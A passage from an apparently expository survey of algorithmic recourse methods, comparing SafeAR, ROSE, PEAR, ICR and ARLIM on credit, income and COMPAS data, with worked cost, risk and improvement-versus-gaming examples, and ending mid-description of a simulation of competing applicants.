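The baseline in these comparisons is SafeAR with β = 0. Wu and colleagues use it to represent FASTAR, since both maximise expected reward, but they did not run FASTAR's own code. They also tested the effect of letting a one-shot method set the destination. For 100 people under 30 in Adult Income, they allowed the planner to aim only for ten counterfactuals generated by DiCE, which did not take into account which steps were likely to fail. Success within 12 steps dropped from 99.7% to 77.4%, and mean cost rose from 4.89 to 5.70.

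### A larger risk for women

On Adult Income, women faced higher and less predictable costs than men. With the risk weight β set to 0, their mean cost was 4.56 against 2.84 for men, and the variance was 1.41 against 1.12. Raising β to 0.5 cut the variance by about half for men, to 0.57, but only by a fifth for women, to 1.11. Risk aversion helped both groups but increased the inequality between them, widening the gap in VaR₉₅ from 1.40 to 1.59.

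Wu and colleagues gave women and men the same action costs and success probabilities. They attribute the gap to the decision model, which affects how many steps each group needs. Differences in starting profiles, such as education and working hours, presumably also contribute. The gap in practice could be larger or smaller, since women and men may not have equal chances of getting the same job.

The differences on Adult Income were statistically significant and persisted with a second set of costs and probabilities. On German Credit, women's mean cost was 1.72 and men's was 1.61, but the difference was not significant with only 103 women and 178 men.

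### Probabilities set by hand

All of these results depend on costs and success rates that Wu and colleagues chose from general knowledge. In their model of Adult Income, moving up a level of education costs 2 units. An attempt at a bachelor's degree succeeds 90% of the time, a master's always and a doctorate 80%. Trying to get a professional job costs 1 unit and succeeds half the time. In German Credit, trying to buy a home also costs 1 unit and succeeds 40% of the time. Wu and colleagues say these figures should ideally be specific to each person, but they used the same ones for everyone in a dataset.

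The experiments on the datasets also assume that a failed action leaves the applicant exactly where she was, so the danger in policy B, that a failed job change leaves her unemployed, never arises. SafeAR reduced only the variation caused by repeated attempts in these experiments. It could handle job loss if the designer included that outcome in the transition function, but nobody has tested how much SafeAR would help.

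Better probabilities are hard to get. SafeAR needs the share of people who succeed among those who try to change jobs, which differs from the share who change jobs in a year. This limits the use of behavioural records like those from which the method in *Follow the Herd* infers costs. An applicant who sees a VaR₉₅ of 4.44 may take it for a guarantee, but its accuracy depends on guessed probabilities.

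Features that the decision model doesn't use can help measure effort, as with the calories that the health insurer's customer burns. The state may also need such features to estimate risk. For example, the risk that a job change ends in unemployment depends on things like the applicant's contract and industry, which a loan model may not use. SafeAR's formulation allows these features, although the state in its experiments contained only the decision model's inputs. Collecting them means asking applicants for more personal information, which Wu and colleagues suggest a provider could delete after computing the policy.

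### Errors that accumulate

In SafeAR's experiments a step either succeeds or fails, while ROSE is for people who do roughly what the plan says. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues had already considered such applicants in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Face of Noisy Human Responses*, such as someone who raises their salary by $505 instead of the amount prescribed. Xuan and colleagues object that this approach adds the same amount of error once, at the end, whether the advice is to raise a salary by $500 or by $50,000. In ROSE, they add error at every step and make it larger for larger changes.

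Suppose that action i should take the applicant to the profile sᵢ. She actually lands at s′ᵢ, which the model draws from a distribution proportional to

N(sᵢ, σᵢ²I) · K, where σᵢ² = (size of action i / u) · σ².

The first factor is a normal distribution around the intended profile, with variance proportional to the size of the action. An action of the standard size, u, has variance σ². The second factor, K, is an estimate of how common each profile is in the data, and it shifts the errors towards profiles that real people have. For example, if income and savings usually rise together, the applicant is unlikely to end up with much more of one and much less of the other. The next action starts from s′ᵢ, the profile she actually reached.

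In the main experiments, all features ranged from 0 to 1, u was 0.025 and σ² was 0.0005. An action of size 0.1 counts as four standard actions, so its variance is 0.002 and its standard deviation is about 0.045. Before K adjusts the distribution, an applicant who tries to move from 0.3 to 0.4 on one feature would land between roughly 0.355 and 0.445 two-thirds of the time. The error affects every feature, including those she is not trying to change, which could represent her other circumstances drifting in the meantime. In an example with synthetic data, doubling the length of a plan raised its failure rate from 3% to 12%.

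The applicant's next profile depends only on her current profile and the next action. The process therefore has the Markov property, which lets Xuan and colleagues treat the problem as an MDP. The order of the actions still matters, because an early step determines the region of the data where later errors occur.

The model assumes better compliance than its motivation suggests. Xuan and colleagues cite evidence that people follow instructions at first but comply less over time, yet in their formula an action of a given size produces the same variance at the end of a plan as at the beginning. The normal distribution also makes overshooting as likely as falling short, apart from the effect of K, whereas someone trying to save $5,000 seems more likely to end up with $4,000 than with $6,000.

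### A reward for leaving room

ROSE measures robustness with the invalidation rate, IR, which is the probability that the applicant carries out all the actions with errors and the decision model still refuses her. To estimate it, one simulates the complete plan many times and subtracts the share of accepted runs from 1. (The published pseudocode omits the subtraction and so returns the success rate, apparently by mistake, since the defining equation and the discussion of the results both treat a lower rate as better.)

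The reward for reaching a profile s′ is

r = 100 × (1 − IR), if the decision model accepts s′ and IR < 1 − τ;

r = the model's probability of acceptance for s′, otherwise.

The robustness threshold τ sets how reliable a plan must be. Xuan and colleagues set it to 0.75, so a plan must fail less than 25% of the time. A plan that fails 10% of the time earns 90 points, while one that fails 30% of the time earns at most 1, even if perfect execution would get the applicant the loan. FASTAR's reward would give both plans the full 100 points for acceptance. The lower reward for unreliable plans gives the agent a strong incentive to move past the decision boundary into a region where nearby profiles also pass.

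This reward has no separate term for cost. Only the discount factor of 0.99 directly favours short plans, by taking about 1% off the final reward for each extra step. An extra step is worth taking if it lowers the failure rate from 10% to 8%, since 0.99 × 92 ≈ 91.1 is more than 90. The step's difficulty for the applicant makes no difference, except that a larger change also brings more error.

Although the transitions are Markov, the reward depends on the whole list of actions since the original profile, because the invalidation rate does. Two applicants with identical features could receive different rewards because one took more actions to reach them. Strictly speaking, the state should include the actions already taken, much as an exact version of SafeAR would need to include past costs.

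Xuan and colleagues train the policy with PPO, using two small neural networks and random training profiles as starting points. Training takes about an hour per dataset, most of it spent simulating plans to estimate their invalidation rates. A simpler variant, ROSE-one, assumes the only error comes at the end of the plan and trains in half the time.

### Comparison with FASTAR

Xuan and colleagues tested the methods on 257 refused profiles from German Credit, 200 from Adult Income and 104 from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with predictions of reoffending. The table shows the version of ROSE trained with accumulated errors. The last column is the share of people who got a valid plan multiplied by the share of plans that survived the errors.

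| Dataset | Method | Valid (%) | Failed with accumulated errors (%) | Distance | Features changed | Favourable outcomes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | FASTAR | 93 | 51 | 0.43 | 1.65 | 46 |
| | DiCE | 100 | 32 | 1.12 | 7.78 | 68 |
| | ROSE | 71 | 23 | 0.54 | 1.95 | 55 |
| Adult Income | FASTAR | 100 | 51 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 49 |
| | DiCE | 100 | 45 | 1.10 | 5.21 | 55 |
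| | ROSE | 100 | 4 | 0.22 | 1.02 | 96 |
| COMPAS | FASTAR | 100 | 5 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 95 |
| | DiCE | 100 | 31 | 0.84 | 3.28 | 69 |
| | ROSE | 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 99 |

ROSE's advantage is clearest on Adult Income. It recommended changes more than twice as large as FASTAR's, though still small, and reduced failures from 51% to 4%. On COMPAS, FASTAR's plans were already robust, so ROSE had little to improve.

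The results on German Credit are less favorable to ROSE. Its failure rate was 23%, compared with 51% for FASTAR, but it found no valid plan for 29% of applicants, compared with 7% for FASTAR. The failure rates appear to cover only people with a valid plan, so part of ROSE's lead may come from leaving out the harder cases. Counting all applicants, ROSE would get 55 out of 100 accepted and FASTAR 46. DiCE, which is not designed to be robust, would get 68, but its recommendations are about twice as long as ROSE's and change four times as many features. Different noise settings in training moved ROSE's validity between 70% and 81%, but the share of all applicants accepted stayed between 54% and 57% because the failure rate rose along with validity.

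Recourse plans are easy to make robust if the recommended changes can be any size. Xuan and colleagues found that ROAR's plans on German Credit never failed when the decision model was a logistic regression. But ROAR changed all 20 features and moved people a distance of 10.56, compared with 0.32 for ROSE, so few applicants could follow its plans.

The comparison also has two weaknesses that the table doesn't show. First, Xuan and colleagues treated every feature as actionable, including sex and age, because they wanted to study robustness on its own. ROSE's plans for Adult Income and COMPAS change about one feature on average, and the published averages don't show whether a person could change that feature. Second, the main test used the same amount of error as the training. When they doubled the variance in the test, ROSE's failure rate rose from 23% to 33% on German Credit and from 4%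 to 14% on Adult Income. Those rates were still well below FASTAR's 52% and 59%, but nobody has measured how far real applicants stray from their plans.

### Trying again or aiming further

SafeAR gives an applicant an instruction for every state she might reach, so if a job application fails, the policy already contains her next move. It can also offer her several policies with different risk levels. Wu and colleagues want applicants to choose for themselves, and don't recommend the lowest-risk policy because it may cost more on average. In ROSE, the designer sets the required level of reliability in advance, and the plan is meant to take the applicant far enough past the decision boundary that small errors don't matter.

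ROSE's policy could also give her new advice from whatever state she reaches, but the evaluation doesn't test this. It fixes the list of actions at the start and simulates the whole list, even if the first step goes badly. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes a more realistic situation, "iterative partial fulfillment", in which someone completes only part of a step and then needs fresh recommendations. Updating the advice along the way might prevent some of the failures in the table without longer plans.

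The two models of failure suit different kinds of steps. Someone trying to save money may fall slightly short, while an application for a particular job either succeeds or fails. A single MDP could include both kinds, but it would require estimates of the errors as well as the success probabilities. It would also have to account for people who give up after a failure, which neither system does.

Both systems assume that the decision model stays the same while the applicant works through her plan. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures*, Noorani, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) instead apply risk aversion to uncertainty about the model. They look for a counterfactual that an adjustable share of a set of models would accept. At the most cautious setting, all of the models must accept it. As with ROSE, more certainty generally means a larger change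 for the applicant. A plan that allows for both a new model and imperfect execution would probably require an even larger change.

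## Learning what a change costs and whether it helps: PEAR and ARLIM

In FASTAR and SafeAR, the designer sets the cost of each step, while ROSE hardly uses cost. In all three, an applicant counts as helped once the decision model accepts her. PEAR, which De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues describe in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, learns costs from the applicant's answers to questions. ARLIM, which Kanamori, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement*, learns from later outcomes, such as loan repayments, whether the advice helped people.

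### Costs that differ between applicants

De Toni and colleagues describe an applicant whose monthly spending is high because of medical bills from a recent illness. A standard recourse method would recommend that she spend less, since her profile doesn't show why her spending is high.

PEAR represents what is hard for each person by a list of weights w. Changing feature k from sₖ to s′ₖ costs

C = wₖ |s′ₖ − sₖ| + Σⱼ wⱼₖ sⱼ.

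The first term is the size of the change times its difficulty for this applicant. The sum covers other features that make the change easier or harder. For instance, getting a raise may be easier for a manager than for a junior employee.

The sum also makes the total cost depend on the order of the steps. In an example from the paper, two features start at 1 and should both reach 2, with weights w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 and w₁₂ = 1. Changing feature 1 first costs 1 + (0.5 + 2) = 3.5, while changing feature 2 first costs (0.5 + 1) + 1 = 2.5. For a certificate to lower the cost of getting a new job, as in the software engineer's plan, the weight between them would have to be negative.

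In PEAR, changing one feature can affect the cost of changing another, but never the other feature's value. De Toni and colleagues argue that it is hard to know whether a degree will raise an applicant's salary, but that the applicant can say whether it would make a raise easier to get. This answer is still partly a prediction.

PEAR estimates the weights by asking the applicant to choose between complete plans. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2024) also has people compare whole recourses, but PEAR chooses each question based on the applicant's previous answers.

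### Choosing a question

Each question offers a small set of plans, usually two to four, that the decision model would accept. PEAR looks for the set O with the highest expected utility of selection, which is minus the expected cost of whichever plan she would pick:

EUS(O) = −E_w [ Σ P(she picks plan I | w) × C(I | w) ], summed over the plans in O.

In the software engineer example, with costs measured in months, PEAR estimates a 70% chance that studying is easy for her and a 30% chance that it is hard, perhaps because she looks after children in the evenings. These figures are invented.

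| Plan | Cost if studying is easy | Cost if studying is hard | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, then new job | 5 | 12 | 7.1 |
| Clear store card, then new job | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Certificate at a more distant college, then new job | 6 | 13 | 8.1 |

If PEAR asked her nothing, it would recommend the certificate, at an expected cost of 7.1 months. If it asks her to choose between the certificate and the store card, and she always picks the plan with the lower cost, the expected cost falls to 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2 months. Asking her to choose between the two colleges would not help, because she would pick the nearer one in either case and the expected cost would stay at 7.1 months.

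Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so PEAR adds plans one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises expected utility most. For this purpose, it assumes that people answer without error. This greedy method achieves at least 63% of the best possible value if value is measured as a gain over some baseline. The percentage is meaningless for raw utilities because they are negative costs. The method accounts for only the next question, not later ones.

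### Updating the estimate

PEAR allows for applicants who sometimes pick the worse plan. The probability that she picks plan I is

P(I | w) = exp(−λC(I | w)) / Σ exp(−λC(I′ | w)),

where the sum runs over the plans on offer and a higher λ means fewer mistakes.

The engineer picks the store card plan. With λ = 0.5, she would do so with probability 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 if studying were easy for her and 1/(1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82 if it were hard. By Bayes' rule, the probability that studying is hard rises from 0.30 to

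0.3 × 0.82 / (0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.12) ≈ 0.75.

After this one answer, the certificate plan has an expected cost of 10.2 months, so PEAR would instead recommend the store card plan, which has a cost of 9 months.

The real system does the same with continuous weights. It starts from a mixture of six normal distributions and approximates the update by random sampling. After each answer, it simulates her completing the first step of the plan she chose and generates the next question from that point. This lets it learn about costs that arise only later in a plan.

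### Planning with learned costs

PEAR's planner, W-FARE, combines reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search. One learned policy suggests which feature to change and another suggests its new value. The search builds a tree of possible action sequences and mostly explores the branches that score well under these policies and in earlier trials.

A plan that ends in acceptance earns a reward proportional to ρ raised to the power of its expected cost, and any other plan earns zero. With ρ = 0.9 and costs in months, a five-month plan earns 0.59 and a nine-month plan 0.39. FARE, the planner that W-FARE extends, uses the number of steps instead of the expected cost.

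FARE combines reinforcement learning with tree search, and the search matters as much as the learning. On GiveMeSomeCredit, a public dataset of borrowers, FARE found valid plans for 86% of refused applicants, compared with 70% for tree search alone and 12% for reinforcement learning alone.

### What ten questions gained

De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on 300 refused profiles from each of two datasets, GiveMeSomeCredit and Adult Income, and on another 300 "hard" cases from each, which had especially low scores. They gave each simulated applicant randomly drawn weights and asked it up to ten questions.

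The PEAR experiments measured regret, the extra cost of PEAR's plan compared with the plan it would find if it knew the true weights. Regret is scaled so that a plan made without any questions has a regret of 1. After ten questions with four options each and error-free answers, regret fell to about 0.09 on Adult Income and 0.15 on GiveMeSomeCredit. With two options and noisy answers, it fell only to 0.40 and 0.45. More options help, but they take more effort to compare.

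The table shows results after ten questions with noisy answers. CSCF is an evolutionary search that accounts for costs but does not ask about them.

| Dataset | Applicants | FARE: valid (%), cost | CSCF: valid (%), cost | PEAR: valid (%), cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | All | 90, 286 | 78, 154 | 100, 147 |
| Adult Income | Hard | 71, 439 | 25, 383 | 99, 301 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | All | 86, 162 | 57, 101 | 89, 100 |
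| GiveMeSomeCredit | Hard | 47, 319 | 13, 191 | 58, 262 |

De Toni and colleagues write that PEAR's plans have at least 50% lower cost than those that ignore preferences. That figure fits the fall in regret better than the fall in total cost, which was between 18% and 49% compared with FARE. Some of this reduction probably doesn't come from PEAR's questions, because FARE minimises the number of steps. CSCF's average cost was close to PEAR's for the full samples, but CSCF found plans for fewer people, presumably the easier cases.

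PEAR also performed well with wrong assumptions about how costs affect one another. When De Toni and colleagues deleted every link between costs from its cost model, the average cost for all applicants rose from 147 to 173 on Adult Income and from 100 to 107 on GiveMeSomeCredit.

### Can PEAR rely on the answers?

The simulated applicants had fixed preferences of the form PEAR assumes, and they answered according to PEAR's own formula. The results therefore show that PEAR can recover preferences that fit its model, but not whether real people's preferences fit it. De Toni and colleagues say that a proper test would need people who feel unfairly treated by a decision about their own lives.

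The closest thing to such a test is a pilot study in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024). Twelve participants, mostly university students, played fictional loan applicants and used two interfaces, a guided one inspired by PEAR and one that let them explore and edit plans freely. Some found the guided version quicker, and some missed the freedom of the other, but none of the differences in ratings were statistically significant. Since participants answered for invented characters, the study can't show whether people know what a plan would cost them.

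Preferences may also change while the applicant is following a plan. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) treats them as a random process and derives a limit on how far the cost of a recommendation can drift. If the engineer has a baby after answering PEAR's questions, the cost of the certificate could double even though the features the bank sees stay the same. PEAR could repeat its questions, but Budde and colleagues warn that more questions add to the applicant's mental load.

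The options on offer can influence the answers too. Under PEAR's choice formula, the odds of picking plan A over plan B depend only on their own costs, whatever else is in the set. If a poor third option makes A look attractive by comparison, PEAR will wrongly conclude that A is cheap for her. It also lacks a "none of these" answer. The applicant with medical bills might see two plans that both require her to spend less, and her choice would tell PEAR only which is less bad. (An agent that actually changes what people want raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

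Planning for the uncertainty that remains after the questions is one partial safeguard. PEAR bases its final plan on the average of its estimated weights, whereas *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) considers all the costs that are still plausible.

### Paying down debt or opening an account

Even a perfect cost estimate can lead to bad advice if the lowest-cost way to get accepted does not improve the applicant's ability to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. Paying off debt can also raise the score, but *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that it makes the borrower more creditworthy as well.

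In an invented example, an applicant owes $4,000 on credit cards with a combined limit of $5,000, so she is using 80% of her available credit. The bank requires a repayment rate of at least 75%. It accepts people who use 50% or less of their credit, because 80% of past borrowers in that group repaid. Her own chance of repaying is 60%.

She could pay off $1,500 over ten months. She would then owe $2,500 on a $5,000 limit, or 50%, and her lower debt would raise her chance of repaying to 80%. Or she could spend an afternoon opening another account with a $3,000 limit and never use it. She would then owe $4,000 on a combined limit of $8,000, which is also 50%, but her chance of repaying would still be 60%.

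Paying down the debt is improvement and opening the account is gaming, but a decision model that takes only the percentage as input can't distinguish them. An agent that minimises cost will recommend opening the account. PEAR could make this worse, because the applicant will truthfully say that opening an account is easier.

The bank eventually notices when it retrains. Suppose its data at the 50% level include 100 ordinary borrowers, of whom 80 repaid, and 50 who opened accounts, of whom 30 repaid. The repayment rate is then 110/150, or 73%, which is below the 75% the bank requires. It will refuse everyone at that level, including anyone who has just spent ten months paying off her debt.

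### Advice that has to improve the outcome

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023, replace the requirement of acceptance with one of improvement. ICR recommends the cheapest action a that satisfies

γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ̄,

where Y = 1 is a good real outcome, such as repaying the loan, and γ̄ is the required level of confidence. The notation do(a) means that the applicant actually makes the change, as opposed to merely resembling people who already have that feature value. In the debt example, paying down gives γ = 0.80 and opening the account 0.60. With γ̄ = 0.75, ICR would recommend paying down the debt however easy the account is to open.

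König and colleagues argue that improvement benefits both the bank and its applicants. A bank that guarantees loans to people who gamed its model has committed itself to decisions it knows are wrong. If it gives no guarantee, applicants may make an effort only to find that the model has changed.

Improvement can also guarantee a certain chance of acceptance. Let t be the score needed for acceptance and η the probability that she reaches it. Accepted people have scores of at most 1 and refused people of at most t, so if her expected score equals γ, then γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

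η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 90%. For the applicant who pays down her debt, γ = 0.80 and t = 0.75, so the formula guarantees only a 20% chance. Her actual chance may be much higher, but the guarantee is weaker when the bank is stricter.

ICR comes in two versions. One tailors γ to the individual. It needs a full causal model, with equations for how each feature arises, and a special predictor that takes into account the applicant's original profile and what she did. The other averages over people who share the features that the action can't affect. It needs only a diagram of what causes what, but it assumes that no unmeasured factor influences several of the variables.

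König and colleagues compared ICR with two methods that aim for acceptance, counterfactual explanations and an earlier form of causal recourse. They used four synthetic or semi-synthetic datasets with known causal models. In one, an employer predicts programming skill partly from activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The acceptance-focused methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding commits (saved code changes), and almost nobody who followed them became qualified. ICR recommended a degree or more work experience. Its advice took more effort to follow, but other models trained on the same data usually accepted applicants who followed it too.

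Outside simulations, nobody has the correct causal model. ICR is also the wrong remedy for someone who was rejected by mistake. König and colleagues say that such a person needs an explanation that helps her contest the decision. They also accept that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose.

### When many people take the same advice

The later paper *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a bank or employer retrains its model on data from people who followed its recommendations. Advice is performatively valid if the best retrained model still accepts everyone the original model would have accepted, whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

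The paper proves that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can undermine itself in only two ways. One is by recommending that people change an effect of the outcome. For example, skilled programmers tend to have more GitHub commits, but applicants can use software to generate commits automatically. Once enough of them do, commits stop indicating skill.

The other can arise even when the advice is to change a genuine cause. In an example from the paper, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of them are qualified. Of those without a degree, 45% are qualified, and these qualified applicants are exactly the ones with significant GitHub activity. The employer accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%, so it rejects only people with neither a degree nor significant GitHub activity, and it advises them to get a degree.

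A degree does help, but the refused applicants have less autonomy, an unmeasured trait, and only about 18% of them would be qualified after getting a degree. If they make up 20% of the new training data, the share of qualified people among all degree holders falls to about 43%, and the retrained model refuses everyone with a degree. The advice fails because the original refusal contained information about autonomy that the applicants' new profiles no longer contain.

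König and colleagues give two conditions under which advice to change only causes stays valid. One is that the unmeasured influences take new random values after the applicant acts. The other restricts the form of the causal relationships, and linear models with additive noise satisfy it.

They then retrained models on data in which one third of the people had followed advice. In a college admissions setting based on real grades, the acceptance rate for people who followed the acceptance-focused methods fell by nearly 80%. ICR's acceptance rates did not change in any of the six settings. However, the researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the other methods always recommended changing effects.

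That paper covers a single retraining. Avasarala and colleagues model a lender that retrains repeatedly as applicants keep responding. They look for a stable model, which would stay the same if the lender retrained it on the responses it provokes. On a semi-synthetic loan dataset, full retraining did not settle when responses were strong, while smaller updates progressed more steadily. The theory guarantees convergence only for a response strength of about 10⁻⁸, but the experiments went up to 15, so it helps little in predicting when a real lender's model would settle.

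### ARLIM's task

ARLIM needs no causal model. It gives advice, waits to see how people fare, and adjusts. Each round has one refused applicant, not a whole pool:

1. The agent receives her profile xₜ and a set of actions that she could take and that the decision model would accept.
2. It recommends one of them, aₜ.
3. The environment draws a reward of 0 or 1 and a delay.
4. The agent sees any rewards from earlier rounds whose delay has ended.

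The probability of a reward of 1 is

exp(−ν · c(aₜ | xₜ)) × P(Y = 1 | X = xₜ + aₜ).

The first factor is the chance that she carries out the advice. It falls as the cost c rises, and ν sets how quickly. The second is the chance of a good outcome, given her new profile. The goal is to maximise the average expected reward over all rounds.

This reward can still favor gaming. Suppose the bank also records the number of accounts, so that the two actions in the debt example lead to different profiles, and the agent knows the repayment rates exactly. If 90% of people would open the account and 60% would pay down the debt, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for recommending the account and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for recommending paying down the debt. The agent would recommend the account because the reward counts repayments that would have happened anyway. If the reward were instead the increase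 in the applicant's chance of repaying, it would be 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the account and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for paying down the debt.

### Learning across people, not planning ahead

ARLIM is a contextual bandit, in which an agent observes a situation, chooses one action and later receives a reward. The action doesn't affect which situation comes next. ARLIM makes one choice per person and uses the results to advise other people, whereas FASTAR and PEAR plan several steps for one person.

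It therefore can't discover that a certificate makes a new job easier to get unless someone lists earning the certificate and then getting the job as a single action. But it can learn whether accepted people repay, which querying the decision model can't reveal. To learn this, it has to experiment on real applicants, which the planners avoid.

### The two algorithms and the bound

The main algorithm is a version of LinUCB, short for linear upper confidence bound. To keep the problem small, Kanamori and colleagues pick K profiles that the decision model accepts and let the agent recommend only moves to one of these. It then has to learn only K numbers, the chance θₖ of a good outcome at each profile. It already knows the chance Eₛ that the applicant in round s carries out the advice. In this set-up, LinUCB's estimate is

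θ̂ₖ = Σ EₛRₛ / (λ + Σ Eₛ²),

where the sums cover the rounds in which it recommended profile k, and λ pulls the estimate towards zero when data are scarce.

The agent multiplies each profile's estimate by the new applicant's chance of carrying out the advice, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and recommends the profile with the highest score. For example, let λ be 1, the chance of following any advice be 50%, and the bonus be 2 × 0.5 / √(λ + Σ Eₛ²). A profile with 16 rewards in 40 attempts has an estimate of 0.73 and a score of 0.67, while one with 1 reward in 4 attempts has an estimate of 0.25 and a score of 0.83. The agent recommends the second profile because its fewer attempts give it a larger bonus. This may benefit later applicants, but the current one gets advice that the agent estimates to be worse.

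Delays complicate this. If a reward has not arrived within m rounds, the algorithm permanently counts it as zero. Kanamori and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average expected reward after T rounds falls short of the best possible by no more than

Γ_T = 4/(τT) × [α√(2KT log γ_T) + mK log γ_T],

where τ is the chance that a reward arrives within the window, γ_T = 1 + T/(Kλ) and α = √(2 log(1/δ) + K log γ_T). The shortfall shrinks roughly as log T/√T.

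The guarantee is far too loose to be useful at realistic scales. With the settings from the experiments (K = 200, λ = 20, m = 10 and T = 1,000) and δ = 0.05, Γ_T is about 11, although the reward can't exceed 1. Γ_T doesn't fall below 1 until nearly 200 million applicants have passed through. LinUCB may learn faster than this in practice, but the proof doesn't establish how well it performs in the first thousand rounds.

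LinUCB requires the cost of each action for every applicant as input. PEAR's estimates could supply these costs, as could estimates from past behaviour of how hard each feature is to change. The second algorithm, BwOUCB, doesn't need costs. It trains a forest of randomised decision trees to predict the reward directly from the applicant and the action, and adds its own bonus for uncertainty. BwOUCB has no theoretical guarantee.

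### Experiments with borrowed outcomes

Kanamori and colleagues tested both ARLIM algorithms on Credit Default, COMPAS and a diabetes dataset, with 1,000 rounds per run. The baselines were a method that picks the lowest-cost action available and one that uses a trained verifier to judge whether a change is trustworthy. Both algorithms achieved good outcomes for more people than the baselines on all three datasets, and LinUCB did so at a similar cost. When the researchers added substantial noise to the estimates of who would follow the advice, BwOUCB ended with a higher average reward than LinUCB.

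No one in these datasets followed any advice, so the experiments used other people's outcomes instead. If the agent moved an applicant to the profile of a real person who had repaid, the applicant almost always counted as likely to repay too. This assumes that people who change their features will do as well as people who already had them. That assumption fails when applicants game the model, so the experiments can't show whether ARLIM detects gaming.

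Some of the changes were also impossible. On COMPAS, the agent could change only the numbers of prior and juvenile offences and the severity of the charge, none of which a defendant can reduce through effort. On the diabetes data, it could change a score for family history.

The delays were also short. Feedback took about five rounds on average, so only about five more applicants had arrived by then. In their conference slides, Kanamori and colleagues use the example of a loan whose outcome becomes known two years later. A bank that refuses 1,000 people a year would go through 2,000 rounds in that time, and LinUCB with a ten-round window would have recorded every recommendation as a failure. A longer window would prevent this error, but the bank would still have to wait two years for feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that applicants in the early rounds would still get poorly informed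 advice.

### Outcomes that the lender never sees

A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so ARLIM recommends only changes that the decision model would accept. The resulting data can show that people with a certain profile often default, but not that the model is refusing people who would repay. Suppose the applicant would have a 78% chance of repaying if she reduced her card use to 55%. This meets the bank's 75% standard, but the model would still refuse her, so ARLIM would never suggest this easier target or observe its result. König and colleagues object to limiting improvement in this way, although their alternative requires the causal knowledge that ARLIM was designed to do without.

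The rewards also don't distinguish between types of failure. A zero can mean that she ignored the advice, that she followed it and defaulted, or that the result came too late. The bank would want to respond differently to each, perhaps with an easier plan if she gave up and a different one if she defaulted.

People who manage to pay off debt for ten months may be more reliable borrowers to begin with, but ARLIM would attribute their repayments to the profile they reached. The agent also assumes that everyone who completes the advice gets a loan. If competition leads the bank to refuse an applicant again, the agent will never learn whether the advice would have helped that person repay.

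## Why following the advice may not be enough: a simulation of competing applicants

Four people apply for two places on a PhD programme, which go to the applicants with the highest scores. The lower of the two admitted scores is 0.51, so the university advises the two rejected applicants to raise their scores to this threshold. Both do so and reapply the next year, along with two newcomers, one of whom scores higher than 0.51. That newcomer takes one place, which leaves only one for the two people who followed the advice, so the university has to reject one of them again.

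Ceccon and colleagues use this example to show how recourse can fail even if nobody makes a mistake. The decision model still scores people the same way, and both applicants followed the advice in full. But 0.51 was only the score needed to beat the first year's applicants, and the advice helped make the second year's pool stronger.

The university also has to decide between two people with the same score. In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Shahin Jabbari settles such ties by lottery. Each tied applicant's chance is the number of places left after higher scorers are admitted, divided by the number of tied applicants. Here it is (2 − 1)/2, so after a year of work each applicant has a 50% chance of a place.

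### Fifty rounds of applications

João Fonseca, Andrew Bell and colleagues built the simulation in *Setting the Right Expectations* to find out how often this kind of failure happens. It gives advice by a fixed rule, with no learning agent, and tests how well that rule works when many people follow the advice.

The simulation starts with 100 applicants and offers ten places per round. Each round has five steps:

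1. Between eight and 12 newcomers join the pool. The number is the same throughout a run, and nobody joins in the first round.
2. The decision model scores everyone in the pool.
3. The ten people with the highest scores get places and leave for good. The lowest of their scores is the threshold.
4. Everyone else receives a recommendation, which is the cheapest change that would bring them up to this threshold.
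5. They respond to the advice, or ignore it, and apply again in the next round.

Fonseca and colleagues ran the simulation for 50 rounds and repeated each setting with 20 random seeds. Each applicant has two features, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The decision model is a logistic regression trained on randomly generated labels, so a higher score doesn't reflect real ability. The simulation can therefore show whether advice gets people accepted, but not whether it improves their ability.

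Small differences in the number of newcomers add up over the rounds, because the 90 people still waiting after the first round remain in the pool. With ten newcomers per round, the pool stays at 100. With 12, it grows by two each round and reaches 198 in the last. With eight, it shrinks by two each round, and by round 46 only ten people are applying for the ten places.

### Recourse reliability

The main measure is recourse reliability. Let Cₜ be the reapplicants whose scores in round t are at least as high as the threshold from round t − 1. They have done what the advice required and expect to be accepted. Let Pₜ be the people who get places in round t. Then

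RRₜ = |Cₜ ∩ Pₜ| / |Cₜ|,

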